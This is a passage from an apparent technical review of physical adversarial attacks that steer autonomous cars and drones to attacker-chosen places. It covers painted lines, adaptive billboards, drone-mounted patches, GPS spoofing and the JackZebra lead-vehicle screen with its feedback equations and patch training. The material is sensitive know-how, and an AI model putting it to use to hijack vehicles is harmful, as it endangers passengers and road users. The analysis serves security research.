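Suppose the best score so far is 50. One candidate has a predicted score of 49 with a standard deviation of 1, and another has 45 with a standard deviation of 10. Their expected improvements are 0.08 and 2.0, so the search tries the second, more uncertain candidate. CARLA simulates the drive, the result updates the Gaussian process, and the loop repeats for 600 patterns. Trying every combination of two lines on a coarse grid would take 12,960 drives. At the 20 to 40 seconds per drive that Boloor and colleagues report, that would take three to six days, although they state 45 days.

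For their hijacking test, they replaced "as far as possible from the normal drive" with "as close as possible to a drive the attacker wants". They first recorded the car's steering at a three-way junction with its original command, for example "turn left". Then they changed the command to "go straight" and recorded the steering again, as the target. Finally, they restored the original command and searched for lines that would produce the target steering anyway:

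$$\min_{l,\delta}\ \lVert \vec{\Theta}_\delta - \vec{\Theta}_{\text{target}} \rVert_1.$$

Here $\vec{\Theta}_\delta$ is the list of steering angles when the lines are present. A run counted as a success only if the car took the attacker's exit without a collision or any other infraction.

| Command to the car | Attacker's choice | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right | Straight | 25.9% |
| Turn left | Straight | 23.7% |
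| Go straight | Right | 14.8% |
| Turn left | Right | 14.3% |
| Turn right | Left | 1.4% |
| Go straight | Left | 0.0% |

Cancelling a turn worked about a quarter of the time, while making the car turn left almost never worked. These rates are probably the share of patterns that succeeded during the search, although Boloor and colleagues don't state the number of runs. If so, the low rates are less reassuring than they look, since an attacker needs only one pattern that works. The attacker would also need to know whether that pattern still works when the car arrives a little faster or further to one side, but the paper doesn't report a test of this.

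The result also bears on what happens when the camera image and the navigation input conflict. The network has a separate output branch for each command, so the lines had to make the left-turn branch drive straight. Some patterns did this for five of the six pairs. But a command is much coarser than a target point, so this doesn't show how a model that follows target points would behave.

To find out why the lines work, Boloor and colleagues traced the network's strongest activations back to the pixels that caused them. On a right-hand bend without the added lines, these pixels followed the double yellow line, and the network steered right (+0.58 on its own scale). With the lines added, most of these pixels were on them, and the network steered left (−0.18), much as it did on an ordinary left-hand bend (−0.24). The researchers suspect that the network treated the lines as a kerb. This was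 a single example from a crash attack, so the explanation may not apply to the junction.

### Reacting to the victim and keeping up with it

Painted lines are fixed, so the attacker can't correct the car if it drifts off the intended path. On a longer route, he would also have to paint every junction in advance.

*Adaptive Adversarial Videos on Roadside Billboards* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) addressed the lack of correction with a digital billboard that has a built-in camera. The camera estimates the approaching car's pose (its position and the direction it is facing), and the billboard shows an image that should produce the steering the attacker wants at that pose. The attacker had full access to the target, an imitation-learning network of the same design as in the painted-line experiments.

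To compute an image $M$ for a set of poses $p_i$, the optimiser minimises

$$L(M) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\,\left|N\big(T(f_{p_i}(C_i, M))\big) - s_i\right|\,\right] + R(M).$$

The function $f_{p_i}$ pastes the image into the camera view $C_i$ where the billboard would appear from pose $p_i$. $T$ is a random change in light, blur or position, $N$ is the driving network, and $s_i$ is the steering angle the attacker wants. $R$ penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The loss penalises steering too far as well as not far enough, and hijacking requires both penalties.

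Each image changes where the car goes next, so the poses depend on the images. Patel and colleagues therefore compute an image for the starting pose, work out where the car would move in response, add the new pose and optimise again, until they have a set of images that takes the car along the whole path. During the attack, the billboard shows an image chosen according to the car's current pose.

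They tested two situations in CARLA. In the first, a car driving straight ahead had to move onto the wrong side of the road. No single image achieved this, but a sequence of images did. The same sequence also worked in heavy rain with other traffic, where the car hit another car and a two-wheeler. In the second, a car about to turn right had to drive straight on towards the billboard. One image was enough, in normal light and at dusk.

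In both studies, then, cancelling a turn was comparatively easy. Beyond that, the billboard results are hard to interpret, because Patel and colleagues show individual drives and give no success rates. They also give no figures for how accurately the billboard's camera estimated the pose. (They later extended the work in a journal article, *Overriding Autonomous Driving Systems Using Adaptive Adversarial Billboards* (2022).)

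A billboard also stops working once the car passes it. If it comes into view at 60 metres, a car travelling at 10 metres per second passes it six seconds later. To continue the attack, the attacker would need another billboard at the next junction, or one that moves.

Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023), in *Flying Adversarial Patches*, proposed putting the patch on a drone so that the patch could follow the victim, but tested this only on a dataset. Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023), in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, then tried it in flight. The victim was a very small drone with a camera and a network that estimates a person's position relative to the drone. The drone flies to keep that person in the centre of its view. If a patch makes the network output a position a metre to the left, the drone moves left.

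The attacking drone can carry up to four printed patches, one on each side, and turns to show the victim the one it needs. Before the flight, an optimiser takes several false positions for the person and jointly computes the patches and the best place and size for each in the victim's image. More patches gave better control, but most of the improvement came with the increase from one patch to three, and five were only slightly better.

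During the flight, the attacker's software predicts where the victim would go in response to each stored combination of patch and placement, and picks the one that brings the victim closest to the desired position. The attacking drone then flies to where that patch will appear in the right place and at the right size. The software repeats the calculation as the victim moves. This is already close to JackZebra's method, which chooses from a patch bank, a stored set of patches each optimised for one steering direction.

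The flight results are much weaker than one would expect from the method. With two patches, the attacker had to lead the victim along a smooth curve that swung half a metre to either side. The table gives the victim's average distance from where it should have been.

| Who was in the flight space with the victim | Mean error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Person only (no attack) | 0.57 m | 0.25 m |
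| Attacking drone only | 0.47 m | 0.24 m |
| Person and attacking drone | 0.34 m | 0.22 m |

Hanfeld and colleagues explain that the error in the last row is lowest because the person distracted the victim from the attacker during the second half and happened to walk in a way that reduced the error. When the attacker was alone with the victim, the improvement was 10 centimetres. If the curve was a sine wave, a drone hovering in the middle of it would have had a mean error of about 32 centimetres, lower than in any of the flights. The researchers attribute the large errors to drag from the patch, which limited the attacking drone's speed. Their flights show that a moving patch can attract a real drone, but not that it can lead one along a precise path.

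### Hijacking a whole route through GPS

Another group had already attacked whole routes by faking GPS signals rather than altering the camera image. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them and make a receiver report a false position. Earlier attackers had diverted drones and a yacht this way, but those travel through open air or water. On a road, a random false position soon leads to absurd navigation instructions, such as a left turn in the middle of a motorway.

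In *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2018) got around this for drivers who rely on a navigation app. Their attacker looks for a "ghost" position, up to 400 metres from the real one, from which the route to the driver's destination has the same sequence of turns as the real roads ahead. The app's instructions then fit what the driver sees but lead somewhere else.

The lengths must also match to within 20%. If the first right turn on the real road is 200 metres ahead, the one on the ghost route can be 160 to 240 metres ahead. The attacker makes the ghost move slightly slower or faster than the car so both reach the turn at the same time. He can also shift the false position again later in the drive, which makes many more routes possible.

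Zeng and colleagues built a suitable transmitter for about $223. It could take over a phone's GPS from 40 to 50 metres away, so the attacker could hide it in the victim's car or follow behind. In one test, a car carrying the phone drove in circles about 15 metres from the transmitter for 15 minutes, and the phone never lost the false signal.

In what the researchers call a targeted deviating attack, the attacker leads the victim to a place chosen in advance. Their examples of motives include ambush, robbery and the theft of a self-driving car, which is very close to the taxi scenario in *Beyond Crash*. To see how much choice the attacker would have, they ran their search on 300 real taxi trips in Manhattan and divided the area around each route into 500-metre-wide squares. In the median trip, the attacker could reach about 70% of the squares within 500 metres of the original route, 47% within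 a kilometre and 20% within two kilometres. These figures depend only on the street map and assume that the driver follows every instruction.

Zeng and colleagues asked 40 people to make deliveries in a driving simulator with a map of Budapest, under the pretext of testing the software. Each person had up to four drives, and 38 of the 40 followed the false navigation to the wrong place every time. They could have noticed that something was wrong, because the false route included a highway while the correct one used only local roads.

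This makes it more plausible that a taxi passenger wouldn't notice a hijacking, since a passenger has less reason than a driver to watch the road. But the simulator study also used a false map. JackZebra doesn't tamper with GPS, so a passenger who looks at the map on their phone would see the car leaving its route.

A GPS attacker needs real roads with the right sequence of turns, while JackZebra can in principle lead the victim anywhere the lead vehicle can drive. But a false GPS signal changes the navigation instructions themselves, so the driver has no reason to resist them, whereas JackZebra has to work against the navigation input. Zeng and colleagues expect their attack to apply to self-driving cars as well, but they used human drivers in both their simulator study and their road test.

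### Which parts of JackZebra were new

| Attack | Chosen destination | Decisions controlled | Feedback from the victim | Source travels with it | Normal-looking driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered game screens (Lin and colleagues) | A state of the game | Dozens of moves | Yes, new plan after every move | Not needed, edits the input directly | Not measured |
| False GPS (Zeng and colleagues) | An area of the city | Several turns | Yes, attacker tracks the car | Yes | Yes, 38 of 40 drivers noticed nothing |
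| Painted lines (Boloor and colleagues) | An exit at a junction | One | No | No | Yes, any infraction counts as failure |
| Billboard (Patel and colleagues) | A path near the billboard | One manoeuvre | Yes, car's pose selects the image | No | No, wrong side of the road or missed turn |
| Patches on a drone (Hanfeld and colleagues) | Points along a short curve | Continuous, but no junctions | Yes, victim's pose selects patch and placement | Yes | Not measured |
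| JackZebra (Sun and colleagues) | A place on the map | Up to three junctions | Yes, through a rear camera | Yes | A design goal, measured in simulation |

Every column of the table has an entry above JackZebra's row, and the row for false GPS has an entry in all five. So neither the goal of taking a road user to a chosen place nor any single element of the method was new in 2026. The billboard and the attacking drone were already showing images selected according to what the victim had just done, although Sun and colleagues, in the later version, describe treating hijacking as a closed-loop control problem as their key insight.

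One reason for the overly broad claim may be that the later version cites little of this work. It discusses the drone experiments and calls them "similar in spirit", but its reference list contains none of the papers on painted lines, billboards, game-playing programs or GPS. The painted-line test is the clearest counterexample to the claim, because a crash there counted as a failed attack.

The combination is new, though, and harder than the separate parts. A camera-based attack has to overcome the navigation input again at every junction, whereas a driver who believes false GPS will take the third wrong turn as readily as the first. None of the earlier camera attacks had to get a car through two junctions in a row. The test by Sun and colleagues is also much larger. They report 34 successful hijacks on 39 simulated routes for each of two driving models, while Patel and colleagues show two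 situations and Boloor and colleagues a single junction.

JackZebra's attacker also has to drive the lead vehicle, keeping the right distance and stopping at red lights without losing the car behind it. By contrast, a billboard stays in place, and a drone in an empty room has no traffic rules to follow.

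## How can a vehicle in front steer the one behind it with a screen?

JackZebra's attacker drives in front of the victim vehicle, watches it through a rear camera, and changes the image on his screen when the victim strays from the route he has chosen. Optimising the patches is slow, so Sun and colleagues prepare a small set in advance, each of which steers the victim in one direction. During the drive, the software only has to work out which way the victim should steer and pick the closest patch. Both versions of the paper give the equations and settings for this, but they differ on how much the attacker knows about the victim.

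### What the attacker knows

The attacker in the February version knows the driving model's architecture but not its weights, so he can't compute the gradients he needs for the patches. The later version describes a gray-box attacker, who has the victim's model or a close copy of it, and a black-box attacker, who has no access to the model. "Gray-box" usually means less access than this. An attacker who has the exact model can prepare his patches as well as a white-box attacker can.

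Neither attacker can see what happens inside the victim during the drive, so he doesn't know its predicted waypoints or planned route. At a junction, he can't tell whether the victim will turn left or go straight until it starts to do so. For very sharp turns, the February version suggests a detour in which the attacker lets the victim follow its own route through one junction and hijacks it at the next. Neither attacker can plan this detour, because it requires knowing the victim's route.

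The lead vehicle carries the screen, a rear camera to watch the victim, a front camera to spot traffic lights and stop signs, and a GPS receiver. The February version adds a lidar. The attacker also needs a map of the town and images of its streets to prepare the patches. Sun and colleagues argue that the screen wouldn't look suspicious, since vehicles with digital advertising on the back are increasingly common.

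The attacker can influence the victim vehicle only through its camera. He doesn't alter signs, lane markings or traffic lights, touch the vehicle or its internal network, exploit software bugs, or interfere with its GPS, lidar or radar. The vehicle's navigation input still points to the passenger's route.

### The victim as a system to control

Control engineers have standard terms for this kind of problem. Boyd's lecture slides, *Feedback control systems*, explain them using the example of an electric heater that has to bring a plate to 150 °F. The table applies these terms to JackZebra.

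| Term | Meaning | Heated plate | JackZebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | The system to control | Plate | Victim vehicle |
| Actuator | What acts on the plant | Heater | Patch on the screen |
| Sensor | What measures the result | Thermometer | Rear camera |
| Command | The desired result | 150 °F | Attacker's route |
| Disturbance | An outside influence on the plant | Heat from elsewhere | Victim's pull towards its own route |

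In a room at 70 °F, each watt of heating makes the plate 1 °F warmer, so 80 watts should bring it to 150 °F. If the room is really at 65 °F, the plate ends up 5 °F too cold. An open-loop controller ignores the thermometer and never corrects this. Boyd then adds proportional control, in which the heater supplies an extra 10 watts for every degree that is missing. The error shrinks to

$$\frac{5}{1 + 10} \approx 0.45\ \text{°F}.$$

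It doesn't disappear entirely, because the extra heat flows only while the plate is too cold.

A car needs feedback even more than the plate does, because a car with its wheels turned keeps turning, whereas the plate settles at a fixed temperature when the power is fixed. Suppose the victim's route pulls its steering 8 degrees to the left at a junction, and the attacker, expecting only 6 degrees, shows a patch that steers 6 degrees to the right. At 10 metres per second, the remaining 2-degree error moves a car with 2.9 metres between its axles 2.4 metres to the side in two seconds. An attacker who chose every patch in advance would need to predict the strength of each pull very accurately.

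### From the rear camera to a steering correction

The software repeats the same calculation throughout the drive. According to the February version, a workstation with one consumer graphics card can keep up with the camera's 20 to 30 frames per second, and a car at 10 metres per second moves 30 to 50 centimetres between frames.

First, the software finds where the lead vehicle is in relation to the attacker's route, which is a list of coordinates. It projects the vehicle's GPS position $\vec{p}$ onto the nearest stretch of the route, which gives the point $\vec{q}$, and computes

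$$l_a = |\vec{p} - \vec{q}|, \qquad \Delta\theta_a = \theta_a - \theta_{\text{route}}.$$

Here $l_a$ is the lead vehicle's distance from the route, and $\Delta\theta_a$ is the angle between its heading and the route's direction.

Next, an object detector draws a box around the victim in the rear camera's image. If the box is $w$ pixels wide and its centre is at horizontal position $u$, then

$$d_v = \frac{f\,w_v}{w}, \qquad \Delta\theta_v = \arctan\left(\frac{u - u_c}{f}\right).$$

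The first equation converts the victim's apparent size into a distance, where $w_v$ is the assumed width of the car in metres and $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. The second converts the box's distance from the image centre, $u_c$, into an angle. If the rear camera had the same lens and resolution as the victim's camera, $f$ would be about 672 pixels. A car 1.8 metres wide whose box is 101 pixels wide would then be 12 metres away, and if the box were 59 pixels from the centre, the angle would be 5 degrees.

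The software combines these measurements into the victim's distance from the route, $l_v$, and a total angle, $\Delta\theta$. From them it computes the steering correction $\Delta\varphi$:

$$l_v = l_a + d_v \sin(\Delta\theta_v)$$

$$\Delta\theta = \Delta\theta_a + \Delta\theta_v$$

$$\Delta\varphi = -k_l\,l_v - k_\theta\,\Delta\theta$$

The last line is proportional control. The further the victim is to one side, the more strongly the patch should steer it to the other. The gains $k_l$ and $k_\theta$ set how strongly. (If positive values mean "to the right", the signs work only for a mirrored image, like the picture from a reversing camera.)

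Finally, the software picks the patch whose steering direction is closest to $\Delta\varphi$. The bank has five patches, for −18, −6, 0, 6 and 18 degrees, where negative values steer left. Sun and colleagues optimised the waypoints for these directions, but the victim's controller still sets how far the wheels turn. To avoid constant switching, the software changes the patch only when the desired angle has changed by more than about 4 degrees.

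### A worked example

Suppose the lead vehicle is exactly on the attacker's route and facing along it, so that $l_a$ and $\Delta\theta_a$ are both zero. The victim is 12 metres behind, at an angle of 5 degrees to the right. Its distance from the route is

$$l_v = 12 \times \sin 5° \approx 1.05\ \text{m}.$$

Sun and colleagues set $k_l$ to 0.3 but publish neither its unit nor the value of $k_\theta$, so anyone checking the calculation has to guess. If the unit were degrees per metre, the correction would be only 0.3 degrees, and the victim would have to be 10 metres off the route before the screen showed anything but the 0-degree patch. Radians per metre is a more plausible reading. With the second term left out, the correction is then

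$$\Delta\varphi = -0.3 \times 1.05 \approx -0.31\ \text{rad} \approx -18°,$$

and the screen shows the strongest left patch. If the victim is at an angle of 2 degrees instead, it is 0.42 metres off the route, the correction is about 7 degrees, and the 6-degree patch is the closest.

Leaving out the second term makes little difference here. While the lead vehicle is on its route, $\Delta\theta$ is the same angle used to calculate $l_v$, so the second term mostly repeats the first. At 12 metres, a $k_\theta$ of 1 would have about the same effect as raising $k_l$ from 0.3 to 0.38. In both examples, the software would pick the same patches for any $k_\theta$ from 0 to about 2.4.

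On this reading, the whole bank covers a narrow strip of road.

| Victim's distance from the route | Correction | Closest patch |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 17 cm | Less than 3° | 0° |
| 17 to 70 cm | 3° to 12° | 6° |
| More than 70 cm | More than 12° | 18° |

The February version describes a successful hijack that fits this pattern. The victim's route turns left at a junction, while the attacker's goes straight. The screen starts with the 0-degree patch. Near the junction, the victim begins to drift left, and the software switches to the patch that steers 6 degrees right. Once the victim has gone straight across, the screen returns to the 0-degree patch.

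### Limits of a five-patch bank

Like Boyd's heater, the patch acts only while there is an error. Suppose the victim's navigation pulls it 6 degrees to the left for some time and, for simplicity, that this pull and the patch's effect add up. The patch that steers right cancels the pull exactly, but the software shows it only while the victim is 17 to 70 centimetres to the left of the route. A steady pull therefore keeps the victim slightly off the attacker's route. An ordinary PID controller has an integral term that would remove this error, but JackZebra's equation has no such term.

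A steady pull of 12 degrees is harder to cancel because it is halfway between the strengths of two patches. The software would have to alternate between them, and the victim would weave a little. No patch in the bank is strong enough to cancel a pull of more than 18 degrees.

The same ceiling limits how tightly the victim can turn. With its front wheels turned by 18 degrees, the car would follow a circle with a radius of about 9 metres, which is roughly what a right turn at a city junction needs. At 6 degrees the radius would be 28 metres, far too wide for such a turn. (One example in the February version mentions a 20-degree patch, although the published bank stops at 18.) Three of the failed hijacks were at turns sharper than 90 degrees.

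### What the rear camera doesn't measure

Sun and colleagues call $\Delta\theta_v$ the victim's heading error, but the equation gives the victim's bearing, meaning where the car appears in the rear view, not which way it is facing. A car 12 metres behind and 1 metre to the right has the same bearing whether it is driving parallel to the route, already steering back or about to leave the road, so the software shows the same patch in each case.

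Suppose the victim starts 1.05 metres to the right of the route and parallel to it, and its front wheels turn by exactly the patch's angle. The 18-degree patch turns it left, and the 6-degree patch then turns it slightly further. When it reaches the route, it is heading across it at about 20 degrees. Its distance from the route and its bearing are both zero at that point, so the screen shows the 0-degree patch as the car crosses to the other side. A real victim would probably straighten up sooner because its driving model also tries to keep it in its lane, in which case the attack depends on that lane-keeping.

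At a corner, the published equations can give a correction in the wrong direction. Suppose the lead vehicle has turned right and is 6 metres along the new road, while the victim is still 6 metres before the corner. The victim is then behind the lead vehicle and to its right. The equations give its position as 6 metres to the right of the route and the correction as the strongest left patch, although the victim needs to turn right.

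Victims in the simulation did turn corners, so the software probably does something that isn't in the equations. According to the February version, JackZebra also chooses patches from the map and the planned attack route. In one example, the screen shows a right-turn patch before either vehicle has reached a right turn. The equations would give a correction of zero at that point if both vehicles were on the route. They may cover only keeping the victim in line between turns, with a separate rule for starting a turn, but the paper doesn't state such a rule.

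The distance estimate also gets worse at corners. It is based on the box around the victim being as wide as the car, but when the car turns, the box also includes part of its side. A car 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long, seen at an angle of 30 degrees, looks about 3.8 metres wide. The software would place a victim that is 12 metres away at less than 6 metres. At a bearing of 5 degrees, it would show the 6-degree patch instead of the 18-degree one. The lidar in the February version's threat model could measure the distance directly, but the equations don't use it.

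Boyd lists sensor noise among the disadvantages of feedback, but the rear camera seems precise enough on a straight road. With the focal length assumed above, the centre of the box would have to be off by about 13 pixels to change the correction by 4 degrees, the threshold for switching.

GPS error is a bigger problem. An error of 1 metre in the lead vehicle's position adds 17 degrees to the correction, which is enough to trigger a full-strength patch, and ordinary receivers are often off by several metres. A simulator can supply the exact position, so success in simulation doesn't show that the loop would tolerate a real receiver's error.

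The published formula for $l_a$ also has no sign. If the lead vehicle is 1 metre to the left of the route with the victim directly behind it, the equations put the victim 1 metre to the right and steer it further left. The software may still handle this case correctly. The missing sign matters because Sun and colleagues say that the lead vehicle sometimes leaves the route on purpose to stay in the victim's view.

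### Keeping the screen in view

In the simulation, an autopilot keeps the lead vehicle about 12 metres ahead and matches the victim's speed. The February version doesn't specify whether the autopilot estimates that speed from the rear camera or reads it directly from the simulator, which a real attacker couldn't do. The 12-metre gap leaves room for another car to pull in and hide the screen.

The angle at which the rear vehicle's camera sees the screen changes quickly at a corner. *Patch Attack Invariance* (Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina, 2021) measured how far a patch can turn away from the camera before it stops working. The researchers optimised patches to make an image classifier report one of 15 chosen objects, pasted them into photographs at different angles, and counted how often the classifier reported the chosen object. Success fell steeply at about 60 degrees and was almost always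 zero by 70. Optimising over a wider range of angles helped up to that limit but didn't extend it much. The classifier was a standard ResNet-50 and the attacker had full access to it, so a driving model might have a different limit, but any flat screen looks very narrow when seen almost from the side.

The patch is hardest to read at a sharp corner, where the attacker most needs it. Suppose the road makes a 90-degree right turn and the victim follows 12 metres behind the lead vehicle, measured along the road. For the first 4.4 metres after the lead vehicle has turned, the victim's camera views the screen at more than 60 degrees from face-on. If the victim keeps pointing straight ahead, the screen leaves its field of view once the lead vehicle is 7.1 metres past the corner. The attacker therefore has less than 3 metres of driving, about half a second at 5 metres per second, to start the victim's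 turn with the patch. This is much easier if the corner is rounded or the victim is already turning.

At a red light or stop sign, the lead vehicle brakes and turns off the patch so that the victim's driving model can respond to the signal. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed has reason to do this, because a patch that makes the model plan a path through the junction might also make it ignore the light. When the road is clear, the lead vehicle moves off, returns to the right distance and position, and shows a patch again.

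The pause returns control to the victim at a bad time for the attacker, because a car waiting at a red light is usually about to enter the junction where its own route splits from the attacker's. If the patch reappears a second or two late, the victim may already be making its own turn.

Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris (2022), in *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a more general way to time an attack. Their attacker estimates how capable it currently is of producing an effective image, then decides whether to attack or wait. They tested it in simulation and on a small indoor drone. JackZebra's rule depends only on traffic signals, and nothing in its equations stops the attack when the camera's estimates are poor or the victim has stopped responding.

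### What feedback adds

In the earlier example, a patch that was 2 degrees too weak left the victim 2.4 metres to the side after two seconds. With feedback, the correction changes by 4 degrees once the victim is about 23 centimetres off the route, after roughly 0.6 seconds. By then the victim is facing only about 4 degrees away from the route, and a stronger patch can still bring it back. In theory, feedback therefore lets an attacker use fairly imprecise patches. But Sun and colleagues don't report a test without feedback, so its contribution to their results is unknown.

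*Do Adaptive Active Attacks Pose Greater Risk Than Static Attacks?* (Drenkow, Lennon and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest measurement. It compares static patches with patches that adapt to the camera's position and angle, using image sequences along whole paths, mostly with the camera moving towards the patch, as it would on a car. The attacker had full access to the image classifier and tried to make it report a particular wrong object. The adaptive patches did better by more than 10% overall and by up to 15% for some objects. When the researchers also counted the chance that a defender would detect the attack, the advantage was less clear.

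This gain is modest, similar in size to the one in Chahe and colleagues' robot car experiment, where the screen switched patches according to distance. Both experiments test only part of what JackZebra does. They change the patch to suit the viewpoint, but the attacker always aims for the same wrong output. JackZebra also changes the target output, from "steer right" to "go straight", according to what the victim has just done.

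The classifier's mistakes also didn't affect where the camera went next. In a hijacking, the victim's mistakes change its path, so a single well-timed correction could decide whether it takes the attacker's exit or its own. Feedback could therefore help much more over a whole route than Drenkow and colleagues found for single answers. It could also help less if the patches are strong enough to work without it.

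The later version includes a physical test, but that test used a preset sequence of patches. The feedback loop has run only in simulation, where the lead vehicle's position can be known exactly and the screen updates without delay.

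## How are the patches made to work from changing viewpoints and in changing weather?

The victim's camera never records a patch exactly as the screen shows it, because distance, angle, glare and rain alter the image. Switching to another patch doesn't help if the same rain blurs that one too. Sun and colleagues try to prepare for this in training by using one optimiser to improve the patch while an opposing one disturbs the scene around it. Their patches worked in most of the simulated weather they tried. However, the published training method disturbs everything in the image except the patch itself, so it is unclear how much the training contributed to this result.

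### What changes between the screen and the camera

A camera image that is 1920 pixels wide and covers 110 degrees has a focal length of

$$f = \frac{1920/2}{\tan 55°} \approx 672\ \text{pixels}.$$

A screen of width $W$ at distance $d$ spans $fW/d$ pixels. The table assumes a widescreen display 1.5 metres wide, seen face-on.

| Distance | Width in the image | Screen width covered by one pixel | Share of the image |
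|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 126 pixels | 1.2 cm | 0.48% |
| 12 m | 84 pixels | 1.8 cm | 0.22% |
| 20 m | 50 pixels | 3.0 cm | 0.08% |

Details that are separate at 8 metres blur together at 20 metres. SimLingo also shrinks the image before processing it. If its two 448-pixel tiles cover the full width of the camera image, the screen at 12 metres is only 39 pixels wide and covers about as much of the image as one of the model's 512 image tokens represents.

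Turning the screen 60 degrees away from the camera halves its width in the image again, to 42 pixels at 12 metres. If the lead vehicle is 12 metres ahead and drifts 1 metre to the side, the screen also moves 56 pixels across the image, two thirds of its width when it faces the camera.

Shifting a patch by one pixel can reverse the direction in which the car steers. In the six-pixel model from the first section, a white pixel followed by a black one steered the car 10.2 degrees to the right. If the same patch lands one pixel to either side, the car steers about 5 degrees to the left.

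Glare from sunlight turns a screen's black areas grey, because a screen can't look darker than the light reflecting off its surface. In the six-pixel model, glare that raises the black pixel to a brightness of 0.6 reduces the steering from 10.2 to 5.4 degrees. Rain between the cars hides parts of the pattern, and low sun can tint it.

### Averaging over many views

Early tests found that altered images often stopped working after minor changes in the view. According to *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), some researchers concluded that physical attacks weren't a real threat. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed otherwise with a method called expectation over transformation. The attacker decides in advance how the view might change, and optimises the image for the average result over random changes of that kind:

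$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P\big(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\, d\big(t(x'),\, t(x)\big)\right].$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the altered one, and $t$ a random transformation from the chosen range $T$, such as a rotation or a change in brightness. The first term rewards a high probability for the wrong answer the attacker wants. The second penalises visible differences from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

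At each step, the optimiser draws new transformations and averages their gradients. This works even for a pattern printed on a solid object because, for any viewpoint, each pixel in the rendered picture is a weighted sum of the pattern's pixels plus a constant. The optimiser can therefore trace an error in the picture back to the pattern.

*Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) gives the version for patches, which also averages over scenes:

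$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\, t \sim T}\ P\big(y_{\text{target}} \mid A(t(p),\, x)\big).$$

The function $A$ pastes the transformed patch $t(p)$ into a scene $x$, and the transformations change the patch's location, scale and rotation.

In the six-pixel model, averaging over three positions changes which patch is best for steering right.

| Patch | One pixel too far left | Planned position | One pixel too far right | Average |
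|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, black | 5.0° left | 10.2° right | 5.2° left | 0° |
| Black, white | 8.0° right | 7.8° left | 5.8° right | 2.0° right |

The second patch has the best average, although it steers the car the wrong way in the position the attacker planned for. A real patch has thousands of pixels, so the optimiser has far more ways to find a pattern that works in every position.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 photographs, each altered to make an image classifier label it as a randomly chosen wrong object. Over 1,000 random transformations per photograph, the classifier gave the chosen label 96.4% of the time on average. They then 3D-printed a toy turtle with a pattern optimised to make the classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from different angles, it was labelled a rifle in 82, a turtle in 2 and something else in 16. A baseball patterned to be labelled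 an espresso did less well, with 59 photographs labelled espresso and 10 labelled baseball.

Athalye and colleagues point out that the method gives no guarantee outside the range of changes they chose. For the printed objects, they varied the overall brightness by a factor of 0.5 to 2 and each colour channel by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3, but the largest camera distance was only 1.2 times the smallest. If the distance to a lead vehicle varies between 8 and 20 metres, the largest distance is 2.5 times the smallest. Covering a wider range generally requires a larger change to the image.

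### Preparing for the worst case

A patch can do well on average and still fail completely in one condition. Suppose the attacker tests two patches in three conditions, where a lower loss means the driving model's output is closer to what he wants.

| Patch | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Mean loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

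The first patch has the lower mean loss, so expectation over transformation would select it. Min-max optimisation would select the second, because it does better under the worst conditions an opposing optimiser can find. A hijacker has to succeed at every junction, so the worst case seems the better guide. But this depends on how the car steers at a loss of 0.7. If it follows the patch only when the loss is below 0.5, the first patch works in two of the three conditions and the second in none.

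The six-pixel model has the same problem. Its best worst-case patch is close to plain grey, with both pixels at a brightness of about 0.4. With this patch, the car steers 0.8 to 1.0 degrees to the right in all three positions, which is less than the 1.2 degrees it steers with no patch.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, measured how much the worst-case approach gains with real images. Their opponent has a fixed list of $K$ conditions and decides how much each one counts:

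$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i F_i(\delta).$$

$F_i$ is the loss in condition $i$, and the weights $w_i$ can't be negative and add up to 1. The opponent puts more weight on the conditions in which the attack is doing badly, and the attacker then improves the image for those conditions. If all weights stay equal, the method reduces to expectation over transformation. (Wang and colleagues add a term that keeps the weights from moving too far from equal, because putting all the weight on a single condition makes training unstable.)

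They compared averaging with worst-case training on small photographs, each in six versions that included flipped, cropped and brightened ones. Worst-case training raised the share of photographs for which the attack worked on all six versions by 4 to 7 percentage points across four classifiers, for example from 56.5% to 63.6%. The gain was far larger when a single altered image had to fool four different digit classifiers at once, where success rose from 48% to 90% because averaging had given too little weight to the two that were hardest to fool. Worst-case training therefore helps most when some conditions are much harder than others.

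### JackZebra's version

In the February version of *Beyond Crash*, the opponent changes the inputs directly instead of weighting a list of conditions. The objective is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{\delta_b,\,\delta_s}\ L\Big(y^*,\ f\big((V_d + \delta_b)\odot(1-m) + \delta\odot m,\ \ S_d + \delta_s\big)\Big).$$

$V_d$ is a recorded camera image, and $S_d$ contains the other inputs, such as the target point. The mask $m$ marks where the patch $\delta$ goes. The opponent adds a disturbance $\delta_b$ to the background and another, $\delta_s$, to the other inputs. Both must stay within a fixed limit to keep the scene realistic. The driving model $f$ produces waypoints, and the loss $L$ measures how far they are from the attacker's target waypoints $y^*$, for example a path that turns 5 degrees left.

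In each round of training, the software picks a recorded frame, inserts the patch, adds the current disturbances and computes the loss. It then changes the patch slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Once every $N$ rounds, before changing the patch, it changes the two disturbances in the direction that raises the loss. Sun and colleagues run 1,000 rounds for each patch and repeat this for all five steering directions in the patch bank. They don't give the value of $N$ or the limit on the disturbances, and their published algorithm doesn't include the limit.

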